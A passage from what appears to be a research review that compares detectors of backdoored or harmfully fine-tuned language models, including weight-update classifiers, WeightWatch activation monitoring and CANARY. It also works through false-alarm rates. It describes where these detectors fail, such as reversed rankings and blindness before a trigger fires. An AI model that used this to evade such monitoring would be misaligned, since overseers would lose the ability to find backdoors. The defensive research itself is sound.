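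Paul then tested the classifier on updates made without training, by writing a chosen direction directly into the LoRA matrices. All of them scored lower than every DPO update, an AUROC of 0.00. These updates made the model write incoherent text, so they were not working attacks, and the classifier may have failed because the method that produced them was broken. The result still shows that a classifier trained on one method can rank another method's updates in reverse order. TRACE was tested only on supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether it works on updates made by other methods.

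The low AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 that Bao and colleagues report for singular-value statistics is not a fair measure of Paul's method, although they credit the statistics to Paul. The five statistics they used, from a single layer, match the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Bao and colleagues left out the angles to the average healthy update, which carried the most weight in Paul's classifier.

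### Detectors that run the model

Some methods compare the original and fine-tuned models but also need to run them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight update to monitor a model during use. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions of the update from each layer's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix. It records how closely the model's internal states align with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any later conversation in which the alignment falls outside the recorded range.

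In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan give the range as 93% to 100% for all nine, but their table shows 67% for a LoRA model with several triggers. They think the rate was lower there because some of the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. WeightWatch can stop an attack in progress but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor, because nothing unusual happens until someone uses the trigger. The subspace-overlap test in the TRACE study used WeightWatch's singular directions but not its monitoring, so the test's low AUROC doesn't apply to WeightWatch.

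*CANARY* judges a whole model using 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. It measures how far the fine-tuned model's internal states have moved from the original's, after a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks internal states into simpler features) has filtered out changes in style. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 with only 1% harmful medical advice in the training examples. The abstract reports this result for four models, but the detailed results for 1% cover only this one. The AUROC was about 0.82 for a SmolLM2 model with 5% harmful examples, and rank-4 LoRA training lowered Qwen's to 0.82–0.86.

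The much lower figures for CANARY in the TRACE comparison come from a reconstruction of the method, because Bao and colleagues could find no official code. Their models also used LoRA, with which CANARY had already performed worse.

### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful fine-tunes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes are harmful and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the benign ones, only about 16% of its flags are correct. The detector could flag at most about 1% of benign fine-tunes for half its flags to be correct, and only about 0.1% for 90% to be correct.

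The error rates in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* give a better result. If the method caught 85% of backdoored models and flagged 2.2% of clean ones, about 28% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that all 10 harmful models contain the one backdoor the method finds well and that none of them uses LoRA.

We can't do the same calculation for TRACE, because Bao and colleagues report AUROCs but no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Changing the training settings also shifted the scores without changing their order, so a threshold chosen for one set-up might flag too many models in another.

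The number of benign models tested limits what a perfect AUROC can show. The test on newly written data included 20 models trained only on benign examples. Even if a threshold flagged none of them, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 benign fine-tunes with no false alarms, including the kinds of fine-tunes that weaken refusal.
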